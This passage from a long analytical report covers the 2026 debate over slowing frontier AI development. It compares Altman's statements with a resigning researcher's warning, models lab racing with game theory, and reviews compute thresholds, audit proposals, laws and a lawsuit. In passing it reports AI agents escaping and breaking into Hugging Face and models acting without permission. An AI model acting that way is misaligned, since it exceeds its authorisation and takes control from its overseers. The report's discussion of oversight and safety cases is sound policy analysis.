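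Some of Altman's remarks were more likely a response to Amodei than to Coxon. 赵 reads them as a direct response to the argument over regulation and pace that followed Amodei's essay. Altman's willingness to slow down or stop is part of that argument, as is his complaint about companies that wait for one another. According to 钛媒体, he wanted common safety standards but did not want companies to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before acting, whereas Amodei had wanted government help with the legal obstacles. The two men had appeared at the same conference that day, and Altman's audience would have known about the essay. But Altman had endorsed the essay three days earlier, and his remark about companies with too much power does not address its case for going slower.

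Benioff asked what was behind the past few days, and the simplest explanation is that Altman was answering that question. He talked about faster progress and then gave the two dangers from his recent post. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published on the day of the interview, describes those days as a surge of attention that began with Coxon and grew when chief executives called for a slowdown, so a question about that surge was partly about Coxon. It is therefore fair to say that Altman spoke after Coxon's warning and amid the debate it started, but calling his remarks an answer to the warning would suggest that he had addressed what it said.

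### Coxon's claims beside Altman's words

Altman's words can still be compared with Coxon's claims, whether or not he was answering Coxon. The table includes Altman's post on the two dangers and the Fortune interview because he didn't cover some of these points at Dreamforce.

| Coxon's claim | Altman's nearest remark | How far they agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Losing control is one of two ways AI could go very badly | Concedes the danger; leaves extinction and the date unanswered |
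| Executives are more frightened in private than in public | None | Unanswered |
| Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly | "We will get it right" | Denies it |
| Both companies are racing towards self-improving AI | Safety should not depend on what rivals do | Rejects the race as an excuse; does not give up the goal |
| Researchers should not start a superintelligent RL run without rigorously understanding the system | OpenAI should not train models without a credible safety case | Concedes much of it |
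| A private company should not launch the endgame | The world is right to fear companies with too much power | Concedes the worry; leaves the decision with companies |
| Preventing a race may require a temporary ban | Companies would "slow down or stop" if safety fell behind | Concedes that a halt may be necessary; does not call for a ban |

Coxon's first claim was about what executives believe, and Altman is one of them. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and had apparently said he would rather wreck OpenAI's stock-market listing than go ahead if AI threatened human survival, according to a 13 September Wallstreetcn headline listed below 赵's article. This gives some support to Coxon's account, since Altman apparently takes the possibility seriously enough to plan around it, but it is little evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is.

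Altman comes closest to Coxon's position in calling for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. According to Fortune's summary, Altman said OpenAI should neither train nor deploy a model without a credible case that people can control it, monitor it and keep it aligned with what they intend. Including training matters because July's agents did their damage before OpenAI had released the main model involved. Coxon asked for more, a "rigorous understanding" of the system's mind. OpenAI would also write its own safety case, and would not have to submit it to an outsider unless someone required it to.

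Coxon and Altman differ most on recursive self-improvement, which Coxon wanted the leading companies to at least not accelerate. 钛媒体 reports that Altman mentioned the subject only briefly at Dreamforce and did not describe how the work was going inside OpenAI. He could accept every other point in the table without resolving Coxon's main worry, because a company that is careful at each step may still be building AI that improves itself faster than anyone can check.

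### Why critics rejected the appeal for trust

Gary Marcus responded on the BBC that evening to clips of Altman, Huang and Sanders, none of whom he found credible. In *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026), he points to a long pause after the word "feel" in Altman's sentence about trust, and takes it as a sign that Altman was working out how to bluff his way to the end. This is weak evidence, because people also pause to choose their words carefully.

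Marcus makes a better point with an older clip. Three years earlier, a Bloomberg reporter told Altman that he had an incredible amount of power and asked why people should trust him. "You shouldn't," Altman replied. Marcus thinks that earlier answer was right. Since then, OpenAI has become much more powerful and its models have broken into another company, so there is now more reason for caution. Altman's own argument supports the same conclusion. If people are right to fear that AI companies will gain too much power, they have a reason to want more than the companies' promise to use it well.

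Others had made the general argument before Altman spoke. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) reports that advocates warned against letting technology billionaires regulate themselves and urged lawmakers to listen to independent experts. It was published on 14 September, so it was not a reply to Altman, although it reads like one.

Newton grants that AI companies are flawed messengers who can reasonably be accused of marketing, shifting blame and trying to capture their regulators, but he has urged readers to take their warnings seriously anyway. People can do so without trusting the companies, because a company's warnings against its own interest are easier to believe than its self-serving promises. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

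钛媒体 interprets Altman's remarks more cynically, saying he admitted the problem to help define the rules. OpenAI's lobbying that day partly fits this interpretation. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told a meeting of lawmakers in Washington that the company supported one part of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. That part would make the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers to assess their protections against catastrophic risks. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. 钛媒体 says this was the first time OpenAI had publicly backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

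OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill, which would also stop states from writing their own rules on some of the same subjects. A company might well prefer one federal system to many state ones for selfish reasons. But compulsory verification would still reduce the need for the trust Altman asked for on stage, and OpenAI's support for a law requiring it makes his position more moderate than the headlines about self-regulation suggested.

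### Accepting some harm

By October, Altman had argued in an interview with Politico that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. This follows naturally from his remark at Dreamforce that some accidents are unavoidable. Societies accept road deaths because cars are useful, and a company could not release anything if its products had to be incapable of harm.

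The argument works for harms people can recover from. After a bad year on the roads, for example, a government can lower the speed limit. The argument is much weaker for a permanent loss of control, because nobody could correct the mistake afterward. Altman had called losing control "unacceptable" in September, so the most consistent reading of his position is that he would tolerate ordinary accidents for the sake of progress but not a catastrophic one. Coxon could probably accept that principle, since his complaint was that the race made a catastrophic accident too likely.

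However, the two kinds are hard to tell apart in advance. July's break-in did limited damage, and Altman could reasonably count it among the accidents a new technology has to survive. Amodei saw the same incident as an early version of agents taking over the internet. A company that treats such events as tolerable may become safer by learning from each one, or it may get used to them.

That makes open reporting important to his case, and he promised more of it. On 6 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* that the company would reveal further cases of models acting without permission, none as severe as those already public. Outsiders could not check how severe they were until OpenAI published the details.

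Altman also acknowledged to Politico that he and Anthropic still disagreed about regulation, though he had welcomed Amodei's essay three weeks earlier. He shares much of Amodei's view of the danger and says he would slow down because of it, but he remains more willing than Amodei to let companies judge when slowing down is necessary. In July that judgment came late, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

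## Could a slowdown hold, and had anything slowed by December 2026?

A company that decides for itself when to slow down also has to worry about rivals that keep going. "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing alone, Axios reported. A small example with invented payoffs shows how this pressure works and what might relieve it.

### Two labs and one choice

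Suppose labs A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. Each lab's payoff reflects both its profits and its safety, and higher numbers are better. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B slows, lab A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is therefore one point better for each lab whatever the other does. Both race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. A promise to slow down doesn't change this, because a lab that trusts its rival's promise still gains a point by breaking its own.

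If an inspector catches a racing lab with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *P*, the average payoff from racing falls by *qP*. Racing is then worth 4 − *qP* against a rival that slows and 2 − *qP* against a rival that races. Slowing is worth 3 and 1 in those cases, so it is better whatever the rival does if *qP* is more than 1.

If the inspector catches half of all violations, any penalty above 2 is enough. If it catches one in twenty, the penalty has to be above 20, which is five times the most a lab can win. Heavy fines can't always make up for weak inspection, since a company can't pay more than it is worth. A government also has to be willing to impose the fine, and punishing a leading lab might hurt many voters' savings, since Axios put the share of the stock market tied to the AI narrative at roughly 40%.

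Real labs face this choice again with every model, which gives them another way to enforce a deal. Each can slow down as long as the other does, and return to racing for good if the other cheats. Suppose a lab values each round *d* times as much as the one before it, with *d* between 0 and 1. Keeping the deal is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the deal is at least as good if *d* is at least one half. Two fairly patient labs could therefore sustain a slowdown without a regulator if each could see what the other was doing. Recursive self-improvement makes this harder, because a lab that expects one more round of racing to put it permanently ahead has little reason to fear the other's return to racing.

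### When both labs fear a catastrophe

Suppose instead that a race between the two would end in catastrophe, so that both get 0 if both race. Without penalties, if B races, A now does better by slowing down, because 1 is better than 0. But if B slows, A still does better by racing, so each lab wants the other to give way. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

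If A thinks B will race with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3 − 2*p* to A and racing is worth 4 − 4*p*, so racing is better when *p* is below one half. Two frightened labs can therefore still end up racing if each expects the other to slow down. A penalty with *qP* above 1 would prevent this too.

Anthropic's founding argument is that others will build powerful AI anyway, and less carefully, so it has to be at the front. But in this version of the game, a lab that is sure others will race has a reason to slow down. Anthropic's conclusion needs a further assumption, and at least two would work. One is that its care makes the race safe enough to raise its payoff from racing from 0 to more than 1. Another is that a single careless lab is enough to cause the catastrophe, so Anthropic gets 0 even if it slows down and loses nothing by racing.

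Either assumption could be true, but Anthropic's presence also makes its rivals hurry, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Its rivals can make the same argument. Pachocki defends OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement as the only way he sees to stay at the frontier. If every lab considers itself the careful one, every lab has a reason to keep going, even though most of them must be wrong.

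The payoff of 0 also assumes that a race is certain to end badly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the threshold in Hubinger's estimate, and that the labs otherwise get 2 each. If a catastrophe is worth −*K*, racing while the rival also races is worth 1.8 − 0.1*K*, which is less than 1 only if *K* is above 8. A company that counts a catastrophe as 0, as it might count going out of business, would keep racing until the risk passed 50%. The public loses far more than a company does if everyone dies, so it should want to stop at a much lower risk.

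The example probably exaggerates the disadvantage of a short pause. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer and still released GPT-6 Astra in September. The model took the top score on a widely used index of AI capability. A year-long slowdown would be a much harder test.

### What a limit could measure

An inspector can catch a lab breaking a limit only if the limit applies to something measurable. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because training needs many expensive chips, and chips are easier to track than ideas. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

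On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOPs of training compute, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute") reports that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, though it expects this to cover more of its own models than of its rivals'.

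A lower threshold helps for a while. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every six months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below 10^25 after about 20 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more companies.

This is a problem for any treaty that relies on monitoring large data centers. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed to a proposal called Plan A, under which labs could safely publish their algorithms because someone would monitor every cluster of chips big enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the plan assumed, an unmonitored cluster might be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had said "most" of the released models, so the strongest ones may still have taken more than 10^26. That makes the problem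 less urgent, but better algorithms would bring it back.

Pachocki suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which captures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On 22 November he published the loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Researchers often quote perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and that each lab promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

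Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab under a loss limit would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder. The lab could also find better ways to train while it waited, then leap ahead once the limit rose.

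Two OpenAI models show how large the gap could be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, which Coxon worked on, and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. These scores appear to come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year. At that rate, the 22-point difference is about 19 months of progress, and much of it came from RL. A limit on pretraining loss alone would therefore allow the kind of "superintelligent RL run" that worried Coxon.

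An overall capability score would include the effects of RL, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps. A rise of five points might be a small improvement on one part of the scale and a large one on another. That would make it hard to write "half speed" into a law, though regulators could still limit particular dangerous abilities.

### How outsiders could check

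Dean and Larsen (2026), who both worked on *AI 2027*, propose limiting what companies use their computers for in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want each company to log every job its chips run, including how long it took, who ran it and which model it used. The company would then classify each job as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals. In their illustration, a company that is not pacing uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, while one that is pacing uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers. The company could keep earning money during a slowdown, which makes the proposal easier to win support for than a ban.

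Cotra's simple model treats labor and computers as equally important to progress in algorithms. In that model, cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 20% would slow that progress to about 55% (√(20/66)) of its earlier speed. That is close to half speed, which Amodei's hope for an extra year implies. But a 3.3-fold increase in research labor from AI systems would cancel the cut, so the limit would have to tighten as AI got better at research.

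A lab could cheat by labelling capabilities work as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against determined cheating, and estimate that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a lab that reported spending 20% on capabilities might be spending 26%, nearly a third more than it had agreed to. That may be tolerable if the lab had cut its share from 66%.

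Anthropic has started to publish similar information voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. These are sensible things to track, but a rival has little reason to trust figures Anthropic compiles about itself. Experts told Nolan in July that labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

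In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers could therefore learn whether a redaction had removed important evidence. This arrangement doesn't let OpenAI or a foreign government check the evidence for themselves, and a company deciding whether to hold back a model might want more than METR's conclusions.

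Organizations outside the frontier labs also own powerful computers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's labs and Meta's together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used for other work or split among many owners, so it couldn't easily train a frontier model. But if algorithms keep improving, training a capable model will take less compute, and inspectors who visit only five companies will miss more of that training.

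### How long a lead lasts

If the United States insists on staying ahead, a long slowdown requires China to take part, or at least not to take advantage of it. The best public evidence on the size of the American lead comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the strongest of these are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

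Other measurements differ. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index since January. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Raschka does, put the lag at 3.4 months in mid-2026, down from almost ten around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figures may be more accurate. In October Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability, which matters most for break-ins like July's, at six to seven months.

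These figures limit what one side can gain by slowing down alone, because the extra time a leader gets before losing its lead equals the lead, however sharply it slows. If the leader is three months ahead and drops to half speed while the follower continues at full speed, the follower catches up in six months. The leader does three months' worth of work in that time, which leaves three extra months for safety. If the leader drops to a quarter of full speed instead, the follower catches up in four months, the leader does one month's worth of work, and the gain is again three months.

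Amodei wants an extra year or two and wants the United States to stay ahead. On any of these estimates, he can't have both unless China slows down too. This assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. But followers learn from the leader's published results and can train on its models' output, so they would probably slow down somewhat as well. American labs also have stronger unreleased models, which makes their real lead longer than the public one, though Chinese labs may have unreleased models too.

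Some experts told Nolan that the answer is a deal like those on nuclear arms, with limits on both sides and ways to verify them. Limits on AI would be harder to verify, because a training run inside an ordinary data center is harder to find than a missile silo. In the autumn of 2026 the American and Chinese governments were far from such a deal. The White House had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack, but the agreement did not limit what either country could train.

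### Releases after September

The companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Willison (2026) noted that Fable 5.2 entered Artificial Analysis' ranking in first place. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Fable 5.2 also set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. A week later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

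Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen about 2.6 points in that time, but it rose by 5. A single jump doesn't establish a trend, and Lewis' doubts about such scales apply here too, but this one gives no sign of a slowdown. In April, well before the warning, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) concluded that progress had already sped up on three of the four measures it examined. METR's November results also showed rapid improvement.

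Release dates are a late indicator, however. A model that comes out in November may have finished most of its training before Coxon resigned, and a lab can slow its research while still releasing models it has already trained. Unreleased models are better evidence, and by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had better models than the ones they were selling. Anthropic's curve includes internal models from August, September and November, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three generations of very strong internal models") describes the November one as a marked improvement on Fable 5.2, with much lower pretraining loss. OpenAI's curve also ends with an unreleased model from November.

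According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity. More agents can do more research, so this growth could speed up development even if no lab started a bigger training run.

OpenAI stopped some training in September after a second, smaller escape, and resumed it on 1 October. Its progress might have been even faster without its pauses. But by December, neither the public index nor the labs' disclosures about their internal models showed the lasting slowdown that Coxon and Amodei had asked for.

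### Whether the companies kept their promises

Anthropic partly kept its clearest promise, which was to let outside evaluators in. METR received access to internal data and staff and published its findings within two months of Amodei's essay. But this was a single assessment, with most of the best evidence blacked out. Amodei had promised continuing access like that of employees, and Anthropic planned to embed evaluators from several organizations.

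Anthropic had not promised to slow down by itself. When it published its measurements, it wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift "if there were coordination on pacing the frontier". So it had divided its compute for a race and was waiting for others before changing that division, which is how a lab in the first table behaves.

OpenAI's record was mixed. Altman said in September that it would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". That relieves one source of pressure, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return. On 29 September OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. While Altman was speaking at the launch, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. Basu, who recounts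 that day, also notes that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus, while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

Six companies made a joint promise the same day by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each of them for four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
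2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them again.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

These would probably have helped in July, when OpenAI's leaders failed to grasp what one of its teams had seen. But *P* is close to zero, because the accord's only penalty is embarrassment. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

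### What Washington did

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order on "Super Intelligence", but the order sets no limit on training. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says it replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents and communications, and that it is separate from the accord.

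The order could still affect the debate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, or until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law. If "super intelligence" comes to mean AI of every kind, a bill to ban superintelligence will sound like a bill to ban chatbots, and its sponsors will have to spend time explaining that it isn't.

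The administration had already shown how much delay it would accept. The order Trump signed in June on testing models before release asked for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Even 90 days would have delayed release more than development, because a company can train its next model while officials test the last one.

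Congress had bills to consider but did little with them that autumn. The FRONTIER Act, parts of which OpenAI came to support, dates from July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it that month as a proposal for audits and transparency reports. *A Month of Executive Orders and Congressional Disorder* (Capitol Hill Reader, 2026) lists the notable measures that the two chambers took up between the start of September and 11 October, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor Sanders's ban is among them.

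### State laws and the lawsuit

The states had laws in force or about to take effect, all passed before Coxon's warning. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

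A million dollars is a very small *P* for a company worth over a trillion. It might get a company to file a report on time, but it would not get one to hold back a model that could earn billions.

Illinois goes further on verification with SB 315, signed in July. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, which would probably be late if Kokotajlo's timeline is right but would give auditors years to learn the job if Erdil's is. None of the three laws limits how fast companies can develop AI, although reporting and audits would make such a limit easier to enforce.

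On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which develops Grok, to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

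If the nonprofits won, a court order would stop five competitors at once, so none would fall behind the others and they wouldn't need the kind of agreement that competition law discourages. But the order wouldn't bind Chinese labs, and consumer law is an odd basis for halting an entire field of research. A judge would have to decide that building a dangerous product is an unfair business practice before the product has killed anyone. Filing the suit did not stop any training.

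### What followed the warning and what it caused

Most of what happened in the autumn had a more direct cause than Coxon's post, or began before it. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. In late July, Altman said he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development.

| What followed | Earlier origin or more direct cause | Likely role of the warning |
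|---|---|---|
| Amodei's call for a slower pace, 12 September | Faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in, by his own account | May have affected the timing |
| OpenAI's September pause | Another model's escape | Little or none |
| OpenAI's support for part of the FRONTIER Act, 15 September | A bill introduced in July | Perhaps some, through public pressure |
| White House accord, 29 September | The summer's break-ins | Perhaps some, through public pressure |
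| Order renaming AI, 29 September | Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" | Probably none |
| Lawsuit, 12 November | Years of warnings from company leaders | Plausible, since the suit cites such warnings |
| Publication of loss curves, November and December | The debate about how to pace development | Indirect at most |

The warning most plausibly mattered by making it harder for executives to say nothing. The chief executives who welcomed a slower pace that week might have done so anyway after the summer's break-ins, but a post that spread so widely probably affected when they spoke.

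Coxon had asked researchers at the labs to call for different conditions. Pachocki and Kaplan came closest to doing that when they published data that labs normally keep secret and discussed how to use it to set a limit. Neither said he was answering Coxon, and Pachocki had raised his concerns about the race before Coxon resigned.
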